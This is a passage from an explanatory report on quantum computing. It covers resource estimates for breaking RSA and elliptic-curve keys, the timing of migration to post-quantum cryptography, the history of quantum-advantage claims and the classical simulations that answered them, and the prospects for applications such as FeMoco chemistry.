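| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% gate errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Flat grid, 0.1% gate errors |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, one bit flip per century |
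| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 45,000 | At least 3.14 days | Cat qubits, one bit flip per hour |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 610,530 | 1.25 hours | Cat qubits, one bit flip per century |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Flat grid, 0.1% gate errors |

Speed also determines what an attacker could steal. Babbush and colleagues distinguish "fast-clock" machines, such as superconducting ones, from "slow-clock" machines built from atoms or ions. A bitcoin payment reveals the sender's public key some minutes before the network records the payment. A fast machine could break the key in that time and redirect the money. A slow machine could attack only keys that had been exposed for long enough, including those of about 1.7 million old bitcoin whose public keys have been visible since the coins were created.

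Better methods could lower all of these figures. Before 2024, researchers widely assumed that factoring needed at least as many logical qubits as the key has bits, but a new method then halved that number. Żarski and colleagues note that such estimates describe the best attack known so far. Forecasts based only on hardware progress toward today's requirement are therefore likely to give dates that are too late. However, the estimates in the table could also be too low, because they all assume that gates will work as well across the whole machine as they do on today's small chips, which might not be true.

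### Why a migration date is not a forecast

The estimates changed what cautious people thought possible. In 2018 the US National Academies called it highly unexpected that anyone would break RSA-2048 within a decade. By April 2026 Gidney wrote that there were "legitimate concerns" about code-breaking machines before the end of the decade, and said this was why Google and the internet company Cloudflare were speeding up their switch to new encryption. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues forecast that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key will be broken between 2027 and 2033 if hardware develops as they assume.

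Google also plans to complete its own move to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029. That deadline is not necessarily a forecast of when a code-breaking machine will arrive, though readers could easily take it for one because *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) cites it beside the new estimate. A company can sensibly choose 2029 while thinking that such a machine will probably arrive much later, just as someone who insures a house for a year does not predict a fire in that year.

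An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer able to break the encryption exists. Suppose a hospital encrypts a patient's record in 2026, an attacker copies it, and the record has to stay secret for 20 years. If the quantum computer arrives in 2040, the secret is lost six years too early, and changing the hospital's encryption later can't protect the attacker's copy. If switching every system takes five years, the hospital should have started in about 2015 to protect all such records. The right date for switching depends on how long secrets have to last and how long the switch takes, as well as on when the quantum computer arrives.

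NIST published the first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, and ordinary computers can run them. Żarski and colleagues find that organisations can already change the way they exchange encryption keys at little expense, but that digital signatures and small devices with weak radio links are much harder to change. When part of the protection is cheap and the possible loss is very large, even a small chance that a capable machine arrives early justifies an early date for switching.

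The date does provide some information. A company that brings its deadline forward after seeing lower estimates probably considers an early machine more likely than it did before. But its estimate of the probability could have risen from 1 percent to 5 percent or from 20 percent to 50 percent, and the deadline would be the same. If 2029 passes without a code-breaking machine, the deadline will not be a failed forecast.

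Classical computers set two factoring records within 16 days in September 2026. The second was for the 896-bit number RSA-896, which an Anthropic researcher factored with the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. RSA-2048 remains out of reach for classical computers. The cryptographic alarm of December 2026 did not involve a quantum machine either. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies brought their own switch to the quantum-resistant standards forward to the first half of 2027.

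## Claims to beat classical computers and the replies

No quantum computer has yet factored a number faster than a classical one. When a laboratory announces that its quantum computer has beaten every supercomputer, the researchers have usually chosen a task that runs quickly on their chip and is as hard as possible for a classical computer. They time the chip, estimate how long the best classical method they know would take on a large supercomputer, and announce the ratio of the two times.

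The quantum time in such a ratio is measured, but the classical time is usually calculated, because an actual run would take too long. The calculation gives the time for one known method, and a better method can lower it. LaRose (2024) reviewed these claims in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* and sorted the replies into three grades. A challenge makes the classical simulation much faster or raises doubts about part of the experiment. A weak refutation gives good evidence that a classical computer of the near future could match the experiment. A strong refutation is a classical simulation that finishes sooner than the quantum computer did. Of the 11 claims in LaRose's table, two were refuted, four weakly refuted, two challenged and three unrefuted. One of the unrefuted claims, from D-Wave, has since drawn several replies.

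### Random circuits and the trouble with checking them

The best-known claims use a task called random circuit sampling. Researchers choose a sequence of gates at random, run it on qubits that all start as 0, and measure the qubits to get a string of 0s and 1s. They repeat this with the same circuit up to millions of times. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, in a pattern specific to that circuit, and the task is to produce strings that follow the pattern. A random circuit has no obvious structure that a classical programmer could use as a shortcut.

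Fifty-three qubits can produce nine quadrillion different strings, so in a sample of a million hardly any string turns up twice. Nobody can check the pattern by counting how often each string appears. Researchers instead calculate a score, the linear cross-entropy benchmark:

score = 2^n × (average ideal probability of the strings produced) − 1

Here n is the number of qubits, and the ideal probability of a string is the chance that a perfect quantum computer would produce it. If the machine outputs pure noise, the average ideal probability is 1/2^n and the score is 0. A perfect machine produces more likely strings more often, which doubles the average and gives a score of 1. Errors quickly lower the score. On Google's 2019 chip, each qubit was misread about 4 percent of the time, so all 53 were read correctly in about one run in nine. Gate errors reduced the score further, to 0.002.

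Calculating the score requires the ideal probabilities, which a classical computer is supposed to be unable to find. So for the hardest circuits, researchers score smaller circuits, or circuits of the same size with some gates removed, and extrapolate. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026), a theorist at Berkeley and ETH Zürich, calls the result "a proxy of a proxy" for the fidelity, which measures how close the machine's quantum state came to the intended one. He still thinks the method is sound, because different extrapolations agree and theorists have worked out when the score tracks the fidelity. It does so if the error rate stays below a limit that shrinks as the number of qubits grows. Google's first experiment was right at that limit, and its later one was well below it.

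The score is also open to cheating. One group split Google's circuit in half, ignored the gates joining the halves and simulated each half separately. This took about a second on one graphics processor (GPU) and reached 12 percent of Google's score.

### Google's 10,000 years

On 23 October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had produced a million strings in 200 seconds, using circuits 20 layers deep. It estimated that the supercomputer Summit would need 10,000 years. IBM had replied two days before the announcement, because Google's paper had leaked on a NASA server in September. IBM researchers calculated that Summit could finish in about two and a half days if it stored all the amplitudes across its memory and disks. Nobody has run that calculation, and LaRose regards IBM's challenge as unsubstantiated.

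The most serious challenge came from tensor networks, a technique that turns each gate into a small table of numbers and multiplies the tables together one after another, without writing out all the amplitudes. The amount of work depends mostly on the largest table that appears along the way, so a better order of multiplication can reduce it enormously. In February 2020 a better way of finding the order cut the estimated time on Summit to 195 days.

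In March 2021 two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran a simulation of Sycamore's circuit in about five days on 60 GPUs, but the strings they sampled were correlated. That November, with a third author, they produced a million independent strings in 15 hours on 512 GPUs. In June 2024 another group reported sampling three million strings in 86.4 seconds on 1,432 GPUs, which was faster than Sycamore. The run used 13.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with 4.3 for cooling Google's chip.

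Sycamore's noise made its output easier to match classically. Because its score was only 0.002, a classical computer could match a million of its strings by producing 2,000 good ones and filling in the rest at random. The 2021 group also saved work by accepting lower fidelity. It cut eight connections in the network of tables, and each cut halved the fidelity, leaving about 0.4 percent, still better than Sycamore's. The 2024 group carried out only 0.03 percent of the full calculation.

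Google's estimate of the classical time was therefore more than three billion times too high. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, point out that the 10,000 years was the running time of one algorithm, not a lower limit. Google's description of its own chip was much more accurate. Hangleiter reports that once the new methods made it possible to calculate Sycamore's true score, it matched Google's extrapolated score within the margin of error.

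### Larger circuits and lost photons

Google and other teams had meanwhile moved to circuits that were harder to simulate. The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) sampled from 56 qubits in 2021 and later from 83. Google reached 70 in *Phase transition in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023). Quantinuum used 56 trapped ions and then 98, with fidelities around 10 percent, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for the superconducting chips. Hangleiter finds that nobody has simulated any of these, although the 56-qubit USTC circuit could probably be simulated in a few days on thousands of GPUs. The computation needed for a classical simulation falls only in proportion to the fidelity it has to match, so matching 0.1 percent takes a thousandth of the computation of a perfect simulation. That is still far too much for the bigger circuits.

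In December 2024 Google announced that its Willow chip had finished in under five minutes a sampling task that would take the supercomputer Frontier 10^25 years. Even if classical methods improved against Willow by the same factor as they did against Sycamore, the task would still take more than a quadrillion years. The claim's weakness is that nobody can calculate Willow's score directly.

Random-circuit sampling has since become almost routine. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled from 78 qubits on an IBM machine that customers use over the internet, with no special calibration. Their independent estimates of the fidelity agreed at every circuit depth they measured. The paper is dated 1 December 2026, so classical programmers have had little time to respond.

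Experiments with light fared worse. In December 2020 USTC's Jiuzhang machine sent squeezed light through a network of mirrors and beam splitters and recorded where the photons came out. This took 200 seconds, and the team estimated that a supercomputer would need 2.5 billion years. Running a different experiment would have meant physically changing the optics. LaRose counts Jiuzhang and three later photon experiments as weakly refuted by a single classical algorithm, and Hangleiter writes that classical simulations have caught up with all but one very recent experiment of this kind.

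Hangleiter asked colleagues informally whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, and fewer than half thought so. Most of the doubters seemed to remember that Google's first claim had been overturned but not to know about the later experiments. He compares the evidence to 1980s tests of quantum entanglement, which left loopholes open but gave physicists good reason to be confident. His comparison is fair if one assumes that the machine isn't built to deceive, but the evidence is less reassuring to a customer who suspects the seller of faking the output.

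### Magnets: IBM in 2023 and D-Wave in 2025

Random strings have no use in physics, so some teams chose tasks closer to science. In June 2023 IBM used 127 qubits to simulate a simplified magnet kicked at regular intervals, running circuits up to 60 layers deep. It corrected for noise by extrapolating its measurements to estimate their noise-free values. IBM presented the result as evidence for the "utility" of quantum computers before fault tolerance.

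IBM also stated, in a text that TechPowerUp reposted, that it was not claiming to outperform classical computers and that other classical methods might soon get the right answers, which they did. LaRose lists five papers that refute the experiment as an advantage claim, although IBM had said it was not making one. The replies included a tensor-network simulation by Joseph Tindall, Miles Stoudenmire and two co-authors.

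In *Science* in March 2025, D-Wave researchers reported using one of the company's annealers to simulate spin glasses, magnets whose atoms pull on one another in random, conflicting directions. They arranged the qubits in square, cubic, diamond and densely connected "biclique" patterns. The machine took minutes, and D-Wave estimated that matching the largest cases with a standard tensor-network method would take the Frontier supercomputer nearly a million years. LaRose puts the experiment at 567 qubits, while Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, gives a figure of more than 5,000, roughly the number on the whole processor.

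Two replies appeared the same month. A group at EPFL in Lausanne simulated up to 128 qubits in the diamond pattern about as accurately as the hardware. They described the quantum state with a compact formula and adjusted its settings as the simulation ran. Tindall, Stoudenmire and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York used tensor networks, and *Science* published their paper in May 2026. According to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Dynamics Advance Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions*, which reprints the institute's press release, the team compressed the quantum state into small linked tables and updated them with belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s. Tindall ran many of the first calculations on a laptop. The results agreed with theory and with D-Wave's data for square, cubic and diamond patterns.

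D-Wave answered that its claim still stood. According to Quantum Computing Report, it objected that the Flatiron team did not attempt the biclique pattern, reach the largest three-dimensional cases or compute some of the more complex measurements, and that the team did badly where the interactions between qubits were strongest. These are real gaps, because solving smaller or weaker cases doesn't refute an estimate for the largest and hardest ones.

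D-Wave's evidence for the remaining cases is harder to assess. It cites a study that measures the classical method's errors by comparing its results with the output of D-Wave's own processor. That works if the processor is right, but no independent calculation can confirm that for these cases. Hernández (2026) reported in August, in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, that classical computation was more accurate than a quantum annealer for some spin glasses. If so, an annealer's output is not always a reliable reference for measuring classical errors.

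### Tasks with checkable answers

Several groups have tried to design a task that is hard for classical computers to simulate but easy to check. One approach uses peaked circuits, whose gates look random but whose output favours one string. The designer knows that string in advance and only has to check whether the quantum computer finds it. In 2026 IBM researchers used classical computers to simulate a set of peaked circuits that others had offered as evidence of a quantum advantage. LaRose had already noted that a peaked output can make a circuit easy to simulate.

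An older idea was to hide a secret pattern in the circuit, so that only someone who knew the secret could test the strings. Qiu and colleagues recount that the first such scheme failed because a classical attacker could extract the secret. Features that make an answer easy to check tend to help classical programmers too. Harvard and the start-up QuEra ran a set of structured circuits on logical qubits and described them as approaching the edge of exact simulation, but a classical method replaced each circuit of n qubits with about 2^(n/3) circuits that are easy to simulate. For 48 qubits that is about 65,000 circuits, a modest computation.

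Google made a different kind of claim in October 2025, which it called Quantum Echoes. The Willow chip ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured how far the disturbance had spread. The result is a number instead of a random string, so another quantum computer of similar quality can repeat the computation and check whether the numbers match. Google estimated that Willow was 13,000 times faster than the best classical method on Frontier, and it presented the technique as a step towards working out the structure of molecules. The result is easier to check than a sampling claim, but a better classical algorithm could also overturn it much more easily, because 13,000 is a small ratio for this field. The improvement in classical methods against Sycamore was hundreds of thousands of times larger.

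### IBM and Chicago in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a computation that they said was hard to simulate and could be trusted. It used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, and took about 15 minutes. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, in IBM's press release.

The method, doped Clifford sampling, starts from a random circuit made only of Clifford gates. Classical computers can simulate such circuits efficiently, so researchers can measure directly how accurately the machine ran it. A few extra qubits act as checks, and the researchers discard every run in which a check detects an error. They then make the circuit hard to simulate by adding T gates, but only in places where they don't affect the checks. On IBM's hardware a T gate is only a shift in the phase of later pulses,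 so it adds no noise. The checks catch the same errors as before, and the accuracy measured on the easy circuit also applies to the hard one, minus a small allowance.

Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) report a later version of the experiment in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*. The easy circuit had a fidelity of 0.38. After subtracting the margin of error and about 0.01 for the added gates, they could guarantee at least 0.349 for the hard one, more than a hundred times Sycamore's score. Only about one run in 2,600 passed the checks. The logical qubits detect errors but don't correct them, so 64 of them needed only 12 extra physical qubits.

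That later version exists because the first one lasted only weeks. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, used the fact that the 70 qubits sat in a line. They swept the calculation along the line from one end to the other instead of following the circuit through time. The largest table they needed had 2^35 entries, 256 times fewer than IBM had estimated. On 256 GPUs, they calculated the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published in 37.3 minutes. Producing equally good strings would need fewer calculations, since only 583 have to be right at IBM's guaranteed fidelity. They projected that this would take 10.6 minutes, compared with 16.1 minutes for IBM's run.

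IBM's team then moved the qubits onto a ring, where a sweep must track two edges at once and the tables become far too large. Manabe and colleagues judged that their method could not simulate the new 64-qubit circuit, which has 314 T gates, and they joined the revised paper as co-authors. Martiel and colleagues estimated that current algorithms could not simulate it either, but added that better ones would probably change the time needed.

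In November Qiu and colleagues simulated the ring version on eight GPUs. They produced 1,389 strings in 864 seconds, with a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.908. The quantum computer had taken 870 seconds to produce the same number. They also sampled an earlier 70-qubit circuit from the same family, one without T gates inside it. The experimenters had estimated that this would take a classical computer up to 10^25 seconds, but it took 21 minutes. The qubits in that circuit were so strongly entangled that half of the output bits were equivalent to coin tosses, so the classical computer could draw those at random and work out the rest from a table that fits on two GPUs.

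The checks made the ring circuit vulnerable to classical simulation. Good checks detect a T gate almost anywhere in the circuit except near the end, so the T gates had to go there. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of the 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50. A T gate that late can influence few other qubits before the measurement, so simulating it takes little extra work.

Within a week of that simulation, IBM's team posted another 64-qubit circuit, with 35 T gates in the first half. Qiu and colleagues estimate that simulating it would take tables about two million times larger than their program can handle, and as of November no one had reported doing so. The new circuit uses 7 checks instead of 12, and its guaranteed fidelity is lower, at 0.162. This suggests that more checking makes a circuit easier to simulate, but Qiu and colleagues warn that two circuits don't establish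 a rule, and they found counterexamples to the simplest versions of one.

As with Sycamore, the replies confirmed that the quantum computer had worked as described. Manabe and colleagues estimated a fidelity of about 0.35 for IBM's first circuit, above the minimum of 0.284 that IBM had guaranteed. IBM's method for certifying its own output seems sound, and that may prove more important than the speed claim.

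IBM announced two further advantage claims on the same day. IBM (2026) and the software company Qedma simulated the physics of materials with up to 74 qubits and found that leading classical methods gave inconsistent answers. The disagreement shows that at least some of the classical methods are wrong, but it doesn't show that the quantum answer is right. For that, the researchers rely on their techniques for reducing errors. IBM (2026) and the company Algorithmiq simulated an irregular quantum material, and they trust the result because they validated the process used to compute it. IBM presents all three results together in *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* and expects "the back-and-forth to continue".

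### Which claims fell

| Claim | Qubits | Quantum time | Claimed classical time | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sycamore, 2019 | 53 | 200 seconds | 10,000 years | Fell: 86 seconds on 1,432 GPUs |
| USTC, Jiuzhang, 2020 | None (photons) | 200 seconds | 2.5 billion years | Fell to a classical algorithm |
| IBM, kicked magnet, 2023 | 127 | Not a speed claim | None | Reproduced classically |
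| Google, Willow, 2024 | 105 on the chip | Under 5 minutes | 10^25 years | Stands, but nobody can check it directly |
| D-Wave, spin glasses, 2025 | Up to 567 | Minutes | Nearly a million years | Fell in part; hardest cases disputed |
| IBM and Chicago, line, 2026 | 70 | 16 minutes | Infeasible | Fell in August |
| IBM and Chicago, ring, 2026 | 64 | 14.5 minutes | Infeasible | Fell by November |
| IBM and Chicago, early T gates, 2026 | 64 | Not compared | Not compared | Stands |

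The refuted claims had some feature that a classical programmer could exploit. Sycamore was small and noisy, Jiuzhang lost too many photons, and IBM's first circuit of 2026 was laid out in a line. The claims that still stand mostly involve large circuits with no structure. The computation needed to simulate these circuits classically grows exponentially with their size. Years of work on tensor networks have greatly reduced that computation but have not changed its exponential growth. Hangleiter would regard a method that did change it as major progress.

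Better hardware has helped the quantum side too. Larger circuits have more chances for error, but error rates fell fast enough to keep the superconducting chips' scores near 0.1 percent as circuits grew. Classical methods have caught up with several machines, and better chips have moved ahead again. On balance, the evidence favours Hangleiter's view that a quantum advantage exists for random circuit sampling, but it also suggests that no particular speedup ratio should be trusted in the year it is announced.

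None of the tasks solved a problem anyone needed solved. Hangleiter calls random circuit sampling "(nearly) useless". Its main proposed application is certified randomness, where a client sends a circuit to a remote quantum computer and uses the returned strings as random numbers that the operator could not have fixed in advance. Physicists study spin glasses, so the magnet simulations come closer to being useful, but the researchers chose cases because they were hard to simulate. Some of the practical benefit has gone to classical simulation. Flatiron's team is now extending its classical methods to moving electrons, a harder problem that bears directly on real materials.

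### Competition or overclaiming

This history can be seen as healthy competition. Google published its circuits and its strings, and LaRose credits that openness with speeding up both the replies and the science. Quantum and classical teams now post results for the same problems on a public website, the Quantum Advantage Tracker, whose *Advantage trackers* page lists joint entries from IBM, Algorithmiq and the Flatiron Institute. Tindall sees "a lot of synergy" between the two sides. The July experiment is the best example. Critics simulated the first circuit in August and the second by November, and IBM's team posted a harder circuit after each simulation. All the data were public, and the first critics became co-authors.

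These claims can also be seen as a habit of announcing too much. Google's 10,000 years, D-Wave's million years and the "classically intractable problem" in IBM's press release were all estimates based on the methods known at the time, and classical programmers have since overturned all three, at least in part. The research papers are usually more careful than the announcements. Martiel and colleagues wrote that they expected better simulations, while Gambetta declared a new era. Companies can be careful in public too, as IBM was in 2023 when it said classical methods might soon catch up.

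Both views are accurate. The research has worked as a competition should, and the overclaiming comes from announcing the result before the competition has taken place. IBM promotes the tracker as a way to build the field on "data, not hype", yet it declared the advantage in a press release on the same day it invited outsiders to test the circuit. If IBM had posted the circuit two months earlier, the August simulation would probably have come out before the press release.

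## Which problems a working machine would help with

Better hardware alone would not make the advantage experiments useful. Even a perfectly reliable quantum computer would be slower than a laptop at most tasks. It would be faster only at tasks for which someone has found a quantum algorithm that takes far fewer steps than any classical one. Many forecasts gave a date for the machine but did not address how many such tasks there are.

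The size of the speedup matters too. Suppose the classical work on a problem doubles with each item added, while the quantum work grows as the cube of the number of items. At 20 items, the classical computer needs about a million steps and the quantum computer needs 8,000. At 100 items, the classical computer needs about 10^30 steps, far too many for any machine, and the quantum computer needs a million. Shor's algorithm comes close to this kind of exponential speedup, and physicists hope for others in simulating molecules. A quadratic speedup, such as that from Grover's algorithm, only reduces the number of steps to its square root. At 100 items that leaves about 10^15 steps, each much slower than a classical one.

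### When a quadratic speedup pays off

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, calculated how long a quantum computer would have to run before a speedup made up for its slower operations. They assumed a machine with 10,000 logical qubits that takes 10 microseconds per logical operation, works on all its qubits at once and can connect any pair. No known error-correction scheme allows all of this without slowing the machine down. They compared it with a single classical chip designed for the task and about the size of Nvidia's A100 graphics processor.

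The quantum computer would manage about 10,500 multiplications of 16-bit numbers per second, and the chip 550 trillion, or 52 billion times as many. Suppose both have to evaluate the same function over and over, for example to test whether a candidate solution works. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer needs N evaluations, or calls, where the chip needs N². The two finish together when N equals the ratio of their speeds, which is 52 billion calls. If each call takes only one multiplication, the quantum computer needs about two months to get that far. If each call takes 1,000 multiplications, it needs about 160 years. Larger speedups change the result completely:

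| Speedup | Calls needed to break even | Break-even time at 1 multiplication per call | Break-even time at 1,000 multiplications per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 52 billion | 2 months | 160 years |
| Cubic | 230,000 | 22 seconds | 6 hours |
| Quartic | 3,700 | 0.4 seconds | 6 minutes |

These times follow from the throughputs that Hoefler and colleagues assumed. They wanted a quantum computer to break even within a million seconds, about 12 days, and concluded that a practical advantage needs at least a cubic or quartic speedup.

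Most of the assumptions Hoefler and colleagues made favour the quantum computer. They ignored several of its overheads and compared it with only one chip, although anyone with a valuable problem could rent a thousand. Against 1,000 chips, the 160 years become 160,000. One assumption favours the chip, which reaches full speed only if the function can be split into parts that run at the same time. They also tried the opposite case, which they call extremely unrealistic, where the chip does one operation at a time. Even then, a two-week run with a quadratic speedup allows only several thousand multiplications per call to the function.

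Their claim that these conclusions would hold even if hardware improved by several orders of magnitude is too strong, because the break-even time falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed. A machine 100 times faster than theirs would break even on the 1,000-multiplication function in about six days against one chip, and in about 16 years against 1,000 chips. Quadratic speedups may therefore become useful eventually, but not on the first generations of fault-tolerant machines.

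### Getting data in and answers out

A quantum computer also has to load its data, and each bit takes at least one gate. At one gate per bit, the imagined machine reads a billion bits per second, one ten-thousandth of the classical chip's rate. Loading a terabyte would take it more than two hours, while the chip would need less than a second. This rules out the popular idea of using Grover's algorithm to search a database, because a classical computer could check every record before the quantum computer finished loading them.

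The same limit can cancel an exponential speedup. One quantum algorithm solves large systems of linear equations, which appear throughout engineering, in exponentially fewer steps. But if the equations come from stored data, loading them takes longer than solving them. Reading the answer is a problem too, because each run returns only one bit per qubit. The speedup remains if a short formula generates the equations and the user wants only a summary of the solution, such as an average. Hoefler and colleagues therefore expect quantum computers to help with large computations on small amounts of data.

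### Thirteen problems

In October 2026, researchers from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and several universities published *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien et al., 2026), a list of the greater-than-quadratic speedups they found most promising. They left out quadratic speedups because error correction would probably cancel them. They describe 13 problems for which people can already generate specific cases that a quantum computer should solve faster than the best known classical methods, and at least ten more for which the evidence is still abstract. The list is selective, and other such speedups exist, but it shows how few researchers have found in three decades of searching.

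Seven of the 13 problems come from number theory and the mathematics of encryption, including factoring and the problem behind elliptic-curve keys. Two involve optimisation. Three involve finding a faint pattern in noisy data, such as communities in a network whose members interact in groups instead of pairs. These three have quartic speedups. The last is the kind of forward-and-backward measurement that Google ran in its Quantum Echoes experiment.

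A problem can be on the list without being useful. Kammerlander and colleagues treat matching a hard case to a real need as a separate stage of research. Code-breaking has clearly reached that stage. They also warn that classical methods keep improving. For one of the pattern-finding problems, a recent classical algorithm cut the quantum advantage from quartic to quadratic in some cases, which by their standard would take those cases off the list.

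Some researchers think the usual search for applications, which starts with an important problem and then designs a quantum algorithm for it, seldom works. Quantum speedups depend on very specific mathematical structure, which most real problems lack. These researchers recommend starting from the known speedups and asking specialists in other fields whether they recognise the structure in their own problems.

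### Chemistry and the FeMoco estimates

Researchers mention chemistry more than any other use, and their usual example is FeMoco. This cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur is where the enzyme nitrogenase turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia at room temperature. Fertiliser factories need high temperatures and pressures to do the same, and nobody knows exactly how the enzyme does it.

Working out the mechanism requires the energy of each structure the molecule passes through, and these energies must be very accurate because reaction rates depend on them exponentially. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole, the threshold chemists call chemical accuracy, changes a predicted rate about fivefold. The quantum method, phase estimation, starts from a guess at the molecule's lowest-energy state and measures how fast the state's phase turns, which gives the energy. The closer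 the guess is to the true state, the more likely a run is to return the right energy.

Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues (2016), in *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers*, made FeMoco the standard target. They calculated that 111 logical qubits could do the job, but that with one error in a thousand gates this would take about 180 million physical qubits and 130 days. Later estimates fell much as the estimates for factoring did:

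| Estimate | Orbitals in the model | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reiher and colleagues, 2016 | 54 | 180 million | 130 days | 0.1% gate errors |
| Tensor hypercontraction, 2020 | 76 | 4 million | 4 days | Surface code |
| Google, 2026 | 54 | 89,000 | Under a month | Flat grid, 0.1% gate errors |
| Google, 2026 | 54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% gate errors |
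| Alice & Bob, 2026 | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours | Cat qubits, almost no bit flips |
| Alice & Bob, 2026 | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days | Cat qubits, almost no bit flips |

The 2020 figures are for a method introduced in *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction* (2020), and *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (2024) gives its qubit count and running time. The Google figures come from Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, and the last two from Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*. Part of the fall in running time comes from accepting a larger error. Reiher and colleagues estimated 130 days for an error of 0.1 millihartree, but only 12 days for an error of 1 millihartree (about 0.6 kilocalories per mole). The cat-qubit figures assume even rarer bit flips than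 the estimates for factoring. With an extra layer of protection against bit flips, the smallest machine grows to about 12,000 qubits.

The table also mixes two models of the molecule. The 2016 model has 54 orbitals, the places that electrons can occupy, and each takes two qubits. Other chemists later found that this model missed much of what makes FeMoco difficult. On that model, a standard classical method came within five millihartrees of the nearly exact energy, about three times the error that chemists accept. The chemists replaced it with a harder 76-orbital model, but the smallest machines in the 2026 estimates are still for the 54-orbital model.

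### Whether classical computers already suffice

In January 2026 a classical calculation reached about chemical accuracy on the harder model too. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, started from the many possible arrangements of the electrons. The unpaired electrons on the metal atoms can line up in 35 patterns, and the possible positions of the remaining electrons bring the total to 78,750 configurations. The group found that the low-energy states are fairly simple individually but hard to rank. They screened all the configurations with a method that needs little computation and passed the best ones to more accurate methods. Then they estimated the final energy with two unrelated techniques, which agreed to within about 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

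The calculation took about 2.8 million processor-core hours, or less than a minute on the Frontier supercomputer at its full theoretical speed. But both techniques relied on extrapolation, which has no formal error bound. The best energy with a strict guarantee was almost nine kilocalories per mole higher. Zhai and colleagues estimate that a calculation without extrapolation would take Frontier about 23 hours, while a recent estimate for a quantum computer is 8.6 hours. Kroell and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that builds quantum computers, now call FeMoco a benchmark rather than a demonstration of quantum advantage.

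There is also a general argument, not limited to FeMoco, against expecting exponential speedups in chemistry. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) pointed out that phase estimation needs a good starting guess of the molecule's ground state. If a classical method can produce a good guess for large molecules, it can often calculate the energy as well. If it can't, the quantum computer has to repeat its run too many times. For FeMoco, the simplest kind of guess would have succeeded about once in ten million runs. The group, which included Preskill and Google's Ryan Babbush, concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry in general.

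The classical work on FeMoco fits this argument well. By sorting the configurations, Zhai and colleagues also found a far better starting guess, so a handful of quantum runs should be enough. Sorting made the calculation easier for both classical and quantum computers, but a quantum computer able to run it does not yet exist.

Price is another obstacle. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, asked how low the hourly price of a fault-tolerant machine would have to be to compete with rented classical processors. They tested seven standard problems and assumed $7,000 per hour, roughly what Amazon charges for exclusive use of a 36-qubit IonQ machine. The problems would need a machine with millions of qubits, so this price is generous to the quantum computer. It would be faster than a single processor core on all seven problems, but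 classical computing would be cheaper on six.

FeMoco was the exception. The quantum run would take about 33 hours and cost about $230,000, while Koh and colleagues put the classical cost between $24,000 and $400,000, depending on how they extrapolated it. The size of a molecule did not predict the result. An hour of quantum computing was worth $170 for a cluster with 36 orbitals but only 11 cents for a ruthenium catalyst with 100.

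The best argument for still wanting a quantum computer also comes from Koh and colleagues. They found that published classical energies for P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the body, were wrong by up to 20 times chemical accuracy even though they appeared to have converged. The calculations had become stuck in a state that did not have the lowest energy. A quantum computer could provide an independent check on such results, which would be valuable even if it were expensive. But it would also need a good starting guess, and a wrong classical answer can lead to a poor one.

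Working out a reaction requires calculating many energies, possibly thousands. At one per day, 1,000 energies would take almost three years, while Google's larger design could finish them in under seven weeks. Many companies need a different kind of calculation. Philipp Harbach of the German drug maker Merck KGaA told IEEE Spectrum (Gent, *Quantum Computing's Hard, Cold Reality Check*) that most of his firm's chemistry involves screening large numbers of molecules quickly, for which approximations are good enough. He thought very accurate calculations could help in designing catalysts.

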